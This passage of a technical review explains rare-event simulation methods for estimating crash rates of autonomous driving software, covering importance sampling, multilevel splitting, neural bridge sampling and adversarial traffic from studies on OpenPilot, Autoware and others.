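Evolutionary search finds crashes in complete driving software, but without a base distribution p, testers can't tell how often those crashes would happen in traffic. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned p from recorded highway traffic and then estimated how often a simulated car would get into danger in that traffic. Two of them later applied the approach to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that people were already using on public roads.

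### Learning how people drive

The recordings came from NGSIM, a US Department of Transportation dataset of filmed highway traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained a neural network, the imitator, to drive like the recorded drivers. It receives the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distances to other vehicles along 20 simulated laser beams. It outputs one normal distribution for the throttle and one for the steering, and the simulator draws the car's next action from them. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from recorded ones, and the imitator is rewarded when its actions are misclassified as recorded. This method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains the imitator in simulation, so its training also includes situations that the recordings lack.

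One such network gives only one style of driving, so the researchers trained several and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 parameters in the last layer. Each episode begins by drawing those 404 parameters, plus a starting position, heading and speed for each of six vehicles. That makes 428 numbers, although the paper reports about 500. The vehicles then drive along a simulated copy of the 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, that the cameras had filmed.

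The proposal q changes only the distribution of the numbers drawn at the start. The random throttle and steering choices during the episode have the same distribution under p and q, so their ratios equal 1 and drop out of the importance weight. This avoids the long product over time steps that makes weights uneven in traffic. Even a product of 428 ratios can make the weights unstable, so the researchers let the cross-entropy method shift the average of each network parameter by at most 0.01. This limit also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably humanlike.

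The tests used two cars. A neural network drove the first from lidar (laser distance) measurements. The second used the same network for throttle, but a different network steered it using camera images from a video-game engine.

### What the sampling gained

Each episode's score was its shortest time to collision (TTC). O'Kelly and colleagues explain in an appendix that they measured TTC from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle, so it stays above zero even in a crash. Their example videos include crashes at 0.23, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds, and a run at 0.23 seconds without a crash. The study's thresholds lay between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, so they exclude some crashes and can include near misses. Sideswipes are more likely than front or rear collisions to fall below these thresholds, because a car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are. The abstract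 refers to the probability of an accident, but the figures are probabilities of a very short TTC.

The next table gives them for the lidar car, in dangerous episodes per million, with standard errors.

| TTC threshold | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Weighted sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
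| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

With equal numbers of runs, weighted sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5 at the lowest threshold and 4.4 at the next, but did not reduce it at 0.20 seconds. The table excludes the search for the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. For this car, using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of weighted sampling.

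It did better with the camera car, whose simulations took about 15 times as long. The search used 20,000 runs and the estimate another 50,000. At 0.22 seconds, the weighted estimate was 59 ± 18 per million, against 113 ± 46 for plain sampling with 50,000 runs. The variance was 2.5 to 5 times lower than plain sampling would have given with all 70,000 runs, depending on which estimate is closer to the true rate.

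The researchers had no long plain run of the camera car to settle that question. Its weighted estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds, for example 190 ± 31 against 432 ± 90 at 0.24 seconds. The lidar car's weighted estimate at 0.19 seconds was also about 2.5 standard errors below the long plain run. Either gap could be due to chance or to a proposal that undersamples some of the failures.

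O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 10 to 300P over real-world testing, where P is the number of processors. Most of it comes from running the simulator on many processors, which is up to 30P times faster than real time. With 100 processors, they could simulate up to 3,000 hours of driving in an hour, and plain sampling would benefit just as much. Importance sampling contributes the remaining factor of 2 to 20, which is the increase in the number of dangerous episodes found, while the gain in precision was smaller.

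### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling requires the tester to choose a family of proposals, and with hundreds of variables it is hard to choose well. Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, needs neither a proposal nor weights. It sets a series of thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > γ on the robustness score f, where γ marks failure, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each threshold to the next:

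P(f < γ) = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < γ | f < L₍K−1₎).

Take the normally distributed sensor error x from the first section, but let the system fail above 4.26, so that the failure probability is 10⁻⁵. The score is 4.26 − x. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 values from p and simulate each.
2. Set the first threshold so that the most dangerous 100 pass it.
3. Discard the other 900 and copy each survivor until there are 1,000 again.
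4. Move each copy a little, without letting it fall back behind the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

| Stage | Threshold on x | Threshold on the score | Share that passes | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 2.98 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.09 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |

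Step 4 is a Markov chain, a sequence of random moves in which each depends only on the current position. One suitable move takes 0.8 times the old value plus 0.6 times a fresh draw from p. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, this move alone would leave the normal distribution unchanged. For example, if a copy sits at 2.60 after stage 2 and the fresh draw is 0.5, the copy moves to 2.38, which the tester accepts because it is beyond the threshold of 2.33. If the draw is −0.4, the move would lead to 1.84, so the tester rejects it and the copy remains at 2.60. After enough moves, the copies follow the base distribution restricted to values beyond the threshold, which is the distribution needed to estimate the next conditional probability.

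If the copies were independent, 1,000 per stage would give a relative standard error of about 21%, which plain sampling would need about 2.2 million draws to match. But copies of the same survivor start out identical, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes this dependence as a drawback of using Markov chains. If ten moves per copy make them nearly independent, the total is 41,000 simulations, about a fiftieth of what plain sampling needs. A failure ten times rarer requires only one more stage, whereas plain sampling requires ten times as many draws. *SCARCE* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical share per stage and notes that the product of these shares equals the failure probability only if the last threshold coincides with actual failure.

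The chains can also get stuck. If a system can fail in two ways, the early survivors may all lie near one, and small moves rarely lead to the other. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) tries to prevent this by choosing intermediate thresholds that preserve samples in several directions.

### OpenPilot in sun and rain

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source software for highway driving. A neural network locates the lanes and other cars, and a hand-coded planner chooses a path and speed. The driver must supervise. At the time, the software had run on more than 4,500 vehicles over more than 10 million miles.

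OpenPilot ran on a dedicated dashboard device, so the researchers had to adapt it to ordinary computers. They tied its clock to that of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and forced its control components to run in a fixed order, which made repeated runs more consistent than Apollo's had been. Six vehicles drove along a 1-kilometre road for at most 10 seconds. Each episode had 426 variables: the 404 network parameters from the highway study, each vehicle's position along the road, position in the lane and speed, and four numbers for the weather.

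A failure was a TTC below 0.1 seconds, measured here between the vehicles' outlines, so some near-crashes counted as failures. In about 160,000 plain runs, roughly 1 in 10,000 failed. A run covers about 200 metres at 20 metres a second, which gives one failure per 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues treat this estimate as the truth, but it rests on only about 16 failures. A 90% interval would extend from about one failure per 900 miles to one per 2,100 miles.

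For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to 10 compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. The researchers then trained a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a normal distribution into a more complicated one, on the failures that splitting had found. The density of the new distribution can still be computed, so the flow can serve as a proposal q with importance weights. It produced about 1,000 times as many failures as plain sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. This comparison is fairer than the one in the highway study because it used as many plain runs as splitting and the flow used together, and the gain does not depend on parallel computing.

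The failures fell into four groups, one for each combination of sun or rain with a small or large difference in speed. In one sunny run, OpenPilot's vision network correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but its estimate of that position had also shifted forward. The planner didn't allow enough for the uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone might not have revealed the problem.

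The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles depends strongly on the weather model. By the study's formulas, it rains in about 42% of episodes, always with an intensity of at least 70 out of 100, and it is never night. If such rain fell 5% of the time, the part of the failure rate due to rain would be about eight times lower.

At the simulated rate, 10 million miles of real driving would have included about 8,000 of these failures. Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents, but that doesn't refute the estimate. Drivers could have intervened, near-crashes seldom become public, and most real cars with OpenPilot had a radar that the simulation lacked. The evidence doesn't show whether these factors explain the difference or the simulation overstates the danger.

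### What rests on the traffic model

As with the Michigan cut-ins, agreement with long plain runs supports the sampling method but not the traffic model. The distribution over network parameters is a weak point of both studies. Its spread comes from training the imitator several times, so it mainly reflects uncertainty about one model of human driving, which may not match how much drivers differ from one another. In the OpenPilot study, all five background cars also share a single draw of the 404 parameters. An episode can therefore have five aggressive drivers but not one aggressive driver and four cautious ones, although random noise still varies their actions.

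Crashes also depend on how people behave in the last second or two before impact, which ordinary traffic recordings rarely show, so the imitator has to extrapolate. O'Kelly and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this kind of network resembles recorded drivers in speed, lane changes and hard braking, but agreement in ordinary traffic is a limited check on how it behaves in near-crashes. They acknowledge that the failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that p can be estimated, and argue that the search still finds dangerous situations when p is wrong. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes, and the two studies in this section report only statistical errors.

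### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting uses hard thresholds, so an episode just short of one counts the same as an uneventful drive. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty. At each stage they sample from a density proportional to

p(x) exp(−β d(x)),

where d(x) is how far the score is from failure, and zero if the system fails. With β = 0 this is ordinary driving. As β grows, only failures remain. An episode 2 metres short of failure keeps 14% of its density when β = 1 and 0.25% when β = 3.

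This penalty has a slope, so the sampler can use the gradient of the score (how it changes with each input) to move towards more dangerous episodes. The Markov chain also favours episodes that are likely under p. The failure probability is again a product, of the ratios between the total masses of successive densities, corrected at the end for samples that still haven't failed. A ratio can be estimated well only if its two densities overlap, so a normalising flow reshapes both towards the same normal distribution. This flow and the "bridges" between densities give the method its name.

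Every method ran the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the average squared relative error over ten trials. A method that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3×10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Small car climbing out of a valley | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
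| Car racing, first driver | about 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Car racing, second driver | about 9.5×10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Splitting apparently did worse than plain sampling in the valley problem, which has an irregular failure region. I would not rely on that comparison, because 100,000 plain runs should score about 0.6 at this failure rate and plain sampling's 0.24 was probably luck.

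 The lead of neural bridge sampling over both is more convincing.

The two racing programs, which steer from images, are the closest of these problems to automated driving. Their average scores were almost identical (903 and 899), but the first was about 2.6 times as likely to do extremely badly. The reference rates for these programs come from 2 million plain runs and are uncertain, so Sinha and colleagues report only how much the estimates varied between trials. Those two rows therefore would not reveal estimates that were consistently too low. The racing simulator provides no gradients, so they had to get gradients from a surrogate model. A commercial driving system in a detailed simulator would probably have the same problem.

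### Two automated cars and one gap

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies staged sampling to two interacting automated cars. Blom, at TU Delft, had earlier used the method on air traffic designs. The cars drive at 20 metres a second in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and both try to move into the same gap in the middle lane. One car detects the other once they are close enough, waits a random reaction time of around 0.6 seconds, and turns back if the time to collision is 10 seconds or less.

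The stages are six nested ellipses around each car, which shrink from twice the size of the smallest ellipse that encloses the car to exactly that size. A run reaches a stage when the two cars' ellipses of that size touch. Suppose 30 of 100 runs reach the first stage. The method replaces each of them with three copies and adds ten more copies of randomly chosen survivors, which restores the total to 100. Each copy continues from the moment its original reached the stage, with fresh random disturbances. The method needs no Markov-chain moves, but the tester must be able to save and restore the state of the whole simulation, which is easy here because the cars are simulated only with equations.

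Zaker and colleagues varied the size of the zone in which the one car notices the other.

| Awareness zone, as a multiple of the smallest ellipse | Collision probability, staged sampling | Collision probability, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 1.9×10⁻⁴ | 1.8×10⁻⁴ |
| 1.63 | 8.6×10⁻⁵ | 7.9×10⁻⁵ |
| 1.67 | 7.6×10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.70 | 2.9×10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.74 | 5.4×10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The two methods agree well in the first two rows. The researchers present the plain-sampling zeros in the rows below as proof that staged sampling is superior, but the third row is a reason for doubt. The two non-zero plain figures are exact multiples of one in a million, which suggests a million plain runs per setting. If so, the staged estimate for the third row implies that plain sampling should have found seven or eight collisions, with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding none. Either the number of plain runs differed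 between settings or the staged estimate is too high.

Making the zone 10% larger reduced the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. If the cars are side by side, that 10% means noticing the other car about 35 centimetres earlier. This result can show a designer which parameter matters, but the designer would have to know that parameter's value to within a few centimetres to trust the probability.

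### OpenPilot and staged sampling now

Comma AI has since replaced the software that Norden and colleagues tested. According to the company's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, a driving model trained with a learned simulator replaced the hand-coded planner in 2025, with version 0.10. The notes for *openpilot 0.10* still list full neural control of speed as an experimental mode. In version 0.11, the simulator that generates the training videos is a neural network trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving. The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles and the planner's mistake in the sun are therefore not evidence about the current version.

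The change also affects testing of the new version. Comma AI reports that its driving models used to exploit flaws in hand-coded simulators, and expects this to stop as long as the driving model is smaller than the simulator that trains it. But a test run in the same learned simulator would have the same errors as the training. If the simulator never generated a certain kind of glare, the driving model would not have trained on it and the test would not include it.

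Research on staged sampling continues, mostly on general engineering problems. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) splits the failure probability into successive contributions and draws samples only where a contribution can differ from zero. In the car industry, *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 testing methods with 21 practitioners at one company, including a method based on subset simulation and recorded car-following.

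## Traffic trained to provoke crashes: the Michigan test-track experiments

O'Kelly and colleagues altered only the numbers drawn before an episode began, which kept their weights stable but left every later decision to ordinary chance. A research group at the University of Michigan instead alters the traffic during the drive. Its background vehicles drive naturally except at a few chosen moments, when one may make an adversarial move, such as cutting in or braking hard. The simulator records the move's probability under p and under q so the importance weight can correct for the altered probability.

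### Why the changes have to be sparse

Small changes at many steps make the weights very uneven, as the first section showed. The average squared weight, or second moment, measures this unevenness, and the second moments of independent decisions multiply. If a driver is equally likely to choose either of two manoeuvres and the tester changes the probabilities to 65% and 35%, the second moment for that decision is 0.5²/0.65 + 0.5²/0.35, or about 1.1.

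Eight nearby vehicles that each decide ten times a second make 250 decisions in just over three seconds. If the tester alters each decision enough to multiply the second moment by 1.1, the second moment after all 250 is 1.1²⁵⁰, or about 2×10¹⁰. Most of those decisions don't affect whether the car crashes, but altering them still raises the number of tests needed by roughly that factor. If the tester alters only three decisions, the factor is 1.33.

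Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built their method on this difference. They start from a known lower bound on the variance, μ²(e^D − 1), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the one in use. Every altered decision adds to D, so the bound grows exponentially with their number. They prove that if the tester alters only the critical variables, only those variables contribute to D. A second term measures how much the crash still depends on everything else.

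The proof assumes that the critical variables are independent of the rest. In traffic this is only roughly true, because a car can cut in only if the other cars have left it room. The approach is still plausible, since most crashes involve few vehicles. Of the people killed in American traffic crashes in 2018, 91.5% were in crashes that involved one or two vehicles.

### Choosing the car and the manoeuvre

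In the 2021 simulation, each background vehicle on a highway has 33 options at every step: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. Recorded driving supplies the base probability of each, and a later section examines how well. For option u of a vehicle in traffic situation s, the method calculates

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u).

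The first factor is the exposure, and the second, which Feng and colleagues call the manoeuvre challenge, is the chance that the option leads to a crash with the car under test. The product is the criticality of the manoeuvre, and the sum over all 33 options is the criticality C(s) of the vehicle. The vehicle with the largest sum becomes the principal other vehicle for that step, provided the sum exceeds a threshold such as zero. All the others keep drawing from the base distribution. The principal other vehicle draws from

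q(u | s) = ε P(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u | s) / C(s).

The method applies the defensive mixture from the first section to one decision of one vehicle. With probability ε the vehicle behaves naturally, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to its criticality.

Take a car directly ahead of the car under test, with ε = 0.5 and the options reduced to three. The probabilities are invented.

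| Option | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9899 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |
| Brake moderately | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Brake hard | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.375 | 0.00027 |

Hard braking, which ordinary drivers choose once in 10,000 such decisions, now happens more than a third of the time. If the car ahead drives on at two critical moments and brakes hard at the third, the episode's weight is 2 × 2 × 0.00027, or about 0.001. No single decision can multiply the weight by more than 1/ε, which is 2 here.

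The chance of a crash is hard to estimate because the tester does not know how the black-box vehicle will react. Feng and colleagues used a surrogate in its place, built from the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing model with added randomness. For one car following another, they used reinforcement learning to estimate the chance of an eventual crash from the speed, the gap and the difference in speed, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For lane changes, the method looks one step ahead and averages over what the surrogate might do. For example, if a car ahead in the left lane cuts in while the surrogate stays in its lane, the surrogate is then following that car, and the method already has the crash probability for that situation.

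### What the 2021 environment gained

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars in 400-metre episodes. One used the same driving models as the surrogate, and the other was driven by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The eight nearest vehicles made more than 350 manoeuvres per mile, of which the environment altered 6.5 for the first car and 5.4 for the second. That is under 2%, or between one and two per episode on average.

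To reach a relative half-width of 0.3, the first car needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, a speed-up of about 500. The second car, which used a neural network, needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, a speed-up of about 6,000. The speed-up was larger for the second car even though the surrogate resembled the first, partly because the second car crashed less often, so plain sampling needed more tests.

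The researchers also repeated the tests ten times for each of three values of ε. For the neural-network car, the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, while the main experiment took 23,200, about 2.5 times the highest average. When the stopping point varies this much, a few crashes with large weights probably determine when the interval looks narrow enough. A tester who stops before one of them appears gets an interval that is too narrow.

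### Learning when to act

With ε fixed at 0.5, the weight doubles every time the principal other vehicle faces a critical moment and simply drives on. This is tolerable over 400 metres, but a 25-kilometre trip, at 6.5 critical moments per mile, would contain about 100 such moments, and the weights would again vary enormously.

In a 2023 study, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of the adversarial manoeuvre at each moment, from 0.001 to 0.999. The criticality calculation still picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre. If the network sets a probability of 0.01 at most moments, each of those moments that passes without the manoeuvre raises the weight by only about 1%, and a hundred of them multiply it by 2.7. The network can then set high probabilities only at the most important moments.

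Ordinary reinforcement learning can't train such a network, because nearly all the data come from situations in which nothing could have gone wrong. Feng and colleagues call this the curse of rarity. Their remedy, dense reinforcement learning, removes uncritical states from the training data, meaning states in which no available manoeuvre changes the expected outcome. The learning signal from these states averages zero, so they add only noise.

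Dense learning also connects the remaining critical states to each other. In one simulated crash, a car cut in from the right and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind moved into the tested car's lane and hit it. At ten steps a second, 28 uncritical steps lay between the two manoeuvres. The method links the cut-in directly to the later lane change, so the crash affects what the network learns about both.

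Feng and colleagues prove that dropping uncritical states leaves the average learning signal unchanged and never increases its variance. If the signal is about equally noisy in every state, which they argue is true early in training, the variance is multiplied by the fraction of states that are critical. In the basic highway experiment, training skipped 99.78% of steps, so the variance would fall by a factor of about 450.

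The researchers checked the effect with a falsification exercise in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received 20 points for every crash. They trained it with both ordinary and dense reinforcement learning, changing only the data. The ordinary version never improved, while the dense version learned to raise the crash rate.

### A penalty derived from the variance

A reward for every crash suits falsification, but the proposal that fails most often isn't necessarily the most precise one for measuring a crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore derived the reward from the variance formula. The only part of the variance that the network can change is the average over q_π of 1_F w_π², where q_π is the proposal that the network defines and w_π = p/q_π. They collect the training episodes under a different rule, the behaviour policy b, with weights w_b = p/q_b. Rewriting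 the average for episodes collected that way gives

E_π[1_F w_π²] = ∫ 1_F(x) p(x)² / q_π(x) dx = E_b[1_F w_π w_b].

The reward for an episode is minus the quantity inside the last average:

r(x) = −1_F(x) w_π(x) w_b(x).

A safe episode has a reward of zero, and a crash has a penalty of w_b × w_π. If a crash has w_b = 0.01 and w_π = 0.1, the penalty is 0.001. If the network changes its probabilities so that this crash becomes 100 times as likely, w_π falls to 0.001 and the penalty to 0.00001. The reward does not use a hand-made measure of danger, although the criticality calculation still determines which manoeuvres the network can make more likely. The researchers also rescaled the reward and clipped it to between −100 and 100.

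### Why the network must not train on its own traffic

The behaviour policy in these experiments was fixed, with a 1% chance of the adversarial manoeuvre at every critical moment. The network therefore could not affect how often crashes occurred, and it could reduce the penalties only by making the crashes that did occur more likely under q_π.

In on-policy learning, the usual alternative, the network trains on traffic it generates itself. The penalties then also shrink if the network stops producing the crashes with the largest weights, and crashes it never produces can't affect the training. Feng and colleagues ran this version for comparison. Its crash rate rose strongly during training, apparently a success, but the finished environment underestimated the true crash rate. The version with the fixed behaviour policy gave the same rate as natural traffic.

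Both can happen at once. Suppose a car can crash in two ways, each with a natural probability of one in a million per episode, so the true rate is 2×10⁻⁶. On-policy training raises the first kind to one episode in ten and cuts the second to one in ten million. A run of 10,000 tests then yields about 1,000 crashes of the first kind, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and an estimate of 10⁻⁶. That is half the true rate, with a relative half-width of about 5%. Roughly one run in a thousand includes a crash of the second kind, whose weight of 10 pushes the estimate to 500 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. But a tester who does one run will almost certainly get the low estimate.

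Feng and colleagues also prove that the ideal behaviour policy gives the highest probability to the important crashes that the network currently produces too rarely. Calculating this policy requires knowing the ideal proposal, so they used the constant 1% instead, and they report that 5% or 10% would also have worked.

### The simulated highway

In the basic experiment, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million episodes of natural traffic and 3.15 million of adversarial traffic on a two-lane highway. The adversarial traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58×10⁻⁷ per episode to 3.21×10⁻³, but weighting the results gave the same rate as natural traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within a relative confidence-interval half-width of 0.3 took 91,000 tests on average with adversarial traffic, instead of 190 million with natural traffic.

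The adversarial traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, but it reduced the number of tests needed only by a factor of 2,100, because the importance weights were uneven. With equal weights, reaching the 0.3 precision target would take about 30 crashes, which the adversarial traffic produces in 9,400 tests. With the uneven weights, it took 91,000 tests, which produce about 290 crashes.

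The check against natural traffic is good but limited by the small number of crashes. At the measured rate, 234 million episodes contain about 37 crashes, so the reference value is uncertain by about 27% at 90% confidence. Feng and colleagues also compared the frequency of each crash type and the speed difference at impact, but with about 37 crashes spread over several types, this comparison could reveal only large errors.

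They then varied the length of the trip. On a three-lane highway, the numbers of tests for the same precision were:

| Trip length | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

The gain changes little up to 4 kilometres, then halves at 25 kilometres, the length of an average American commute. This fits how the weights are calculated, since a longer trip has more critical moments and so more ratios to multiply. Still, the cut-in studies could not have attempted anything close to a gain of nearly 1,000 over a whole commute. At a busy German roundabout, the gain was about 2,400.

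These counts exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. Testers don't have to repeat the training for each system if the trained traffic works for several. Feng and colleagues tested a second simulated car in the same traffic without retraining and still estimated its crash rate accurately, about 1,000 times faster than with natural traffic.

### A real car among virtual ones

For the track tests, the researchers used a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor. All the other vehicles were virtual. A simulator generated them, tracked the real car's position by radio and sent their positions back to it, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car physically braked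 and steered in response to the virtual vehicles, but collisions with them caused no damage.

The estimate reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 156 tests at the American Center for Mobility and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues put the corresponding numbers for natural traffic at 25 million and 21 million, and describe their method as on the order of 100,000 times faster. Nobody ran the natural-traffic tests; on a 4-kilometre loop, 25 million of them would cover 100 million kilometres.

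The traffic on the track was also simpler than in the simulations. With the detailed traffic model, the researchers expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so they replaced it with randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and the lane-changing model. The 156 tests therefore measured a crash rate in simplified traffic. By the variance formula, reaching that precision in 156 tests requires at least one test in six to end in a crash. The speed-up of 100,000 reflects both the adversarial method and the easier traffic model, so it isn't comparable with the 2,100 from the highway simulation.

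Although the system could add virtual vehicles to the camera images, the reported crash rates cover only decisions and control. The driving software received the virtual vehicles' positions directly, so the car's cameras and lidar didn't have to detect them. The test could not have produced detection failures like those Fremont and colleagues found in Apollo, which stopped detecting a pedestrian for a second.

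### When the surrogate drives differently

In the braking example, suppose that the surrogate never crashes under moderate braking but the car under test sometimes does. All the criticality then goes to hard braking, and the mixture draws moderate braking with a probability of 0.5 × 0.01, half its rate in ordinary traffic. Crashes under moderate braking almost never appear in the test, so the estimate comes out too low unless the tester runs about as many episodes as plain sampling needs.

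Yang and colleagues respond by using several surrogates at once. They average the adversarial traffic distributions designed for each one, so a manoeuvre becomes more frequent if it is dangerous for any one surrogate. The wider coverage reduces precision. With three equally weighted surrogates, the average gives a manoeuvre at least a third of the probability that the best-matching surrogate alone would give it. Each critical moment can therefore make the weight up to three times larger than with that surrogate alone, and three critical moments could make it 27 times larger.

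To recover some of the lost efficiency, Yang and colleagues adjust each surrogate's share of the mixture during testing. They use dense reinforcement learning to estimate the real car's chance of crashing for each situation and manoeuvre, and least squares to find the mixture of surrogates that best fits those estimates. The search concentrates on manoeuvres where the real car and the current mixture differ most. They report that, in simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than testing with either natural traffic or adversarial traffic built on a single surrogate.

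The remedy covers only failures that at least one surrogate shares. The training updates its estimates only in situations where some surrogate predicts danger. If every surrogate puts the chance of a crash from a manoeuvre at zero, so does any mixture of them, even after the real car has crashed. None of the usual driving models would be a suitable surrogate for software with a peculiar fault, such as mistaking two cars side by side for one.

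### Autoware.Universe in 2026

The Michigan group has since combined these methods into a proposed third-party safety test. In October 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reported the results for Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, on a simulated copy of Mcity. A May 2025 preprint of the study had already reported the crash rate.

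The first part of the assessment resembles a driving licence test. It covers 14 driving competencies, with 33 to 99 test cases for each. The testers ran every case three times, and a single collision meant failing the competency. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14: responding to a car that cuts in, following another car, responding to a car travelling in the same direction that drifts over, stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light.

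| Failed competency | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| Oncoming car turning left across the path | 297 | 56% |
| Another car entering the roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
| Another car turning right | 216 | 3% |
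| Turning left across traffic | 273 | 3% |

These percentages aren't failure rates, because the testers chose more cases from the riskiest situations, which they defined by how hard the car would have to brake, and left out cases where a collision was unavoidable. The result for each competency also doesn't show how often collisions happened, since 7 collisions in 273 left turns count the same as 78 in 99 pedestrian crossings.

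Passing is also weaker evidence than the 95% confidence level suggests. The testers chose the cases to reach that level, but it depends partly on an assumption in Part I of the study, which describes the method. In that part's cut-in example, the assumption is that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones.

The second part of the assessment uses the adversarial traffic to estimate a crash rate. The car drove laps of a route with signalised junctions and roundabouts among simulated drivers, whose errors the group had adjusted until their crash rate matched police statistics. Over about 3,500 laps, which took around 936 hours of computing, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01×10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human baseline of 3.00×10⁻⁶ per mile, or one every 333,000 miles, which comes from crashes in Michigan between 2016 and 2021.

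Several features of the test make the factor of 1,000 uncertain, though none is likely to account for a gap that large. The simulation counts every contact, including those at less than 5 miles an hour, many of which would never appear in a police report, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the software. Two other features favor the software. The testers gave Autoware.Universe the true positions of all road users and bypassed its perception, so it made no detection errors. They also used a model of human driving as the surrogate, so the adversarial traffic may have missed faults that human drivers don't share.

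The same group's 2023 track test suggests that the traffic model can matter more. If the 21 million natural tests at Mcity came from the sample-size formula, the estimated crash rate was about 1.4 per million tests. If each test covered a mile, the 2026 rate at the same site is about 2,000 times higher, a difference far larger than the 30% half-width of the 2023 estimate. The group had changed both the version of Autoware and the simulated drivers in the meantime, so it isn't clear which accounts for the difference.

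Importance sampling with adversarial traffic would also save a large amount of computing only for a safer car than the one tested. A car that crashes once every 332 miles needs about 10,000 miles of plain simulation to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, while one as safe as the human baseline would need about 10 million.

The laps also revealed faults that the testers had not looked for, and Part II describes three:

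- At a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into the path of Autoware.Universe. The software planned a new route around it and then got stuck there. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The group reported the fault, and the developers fixed it.
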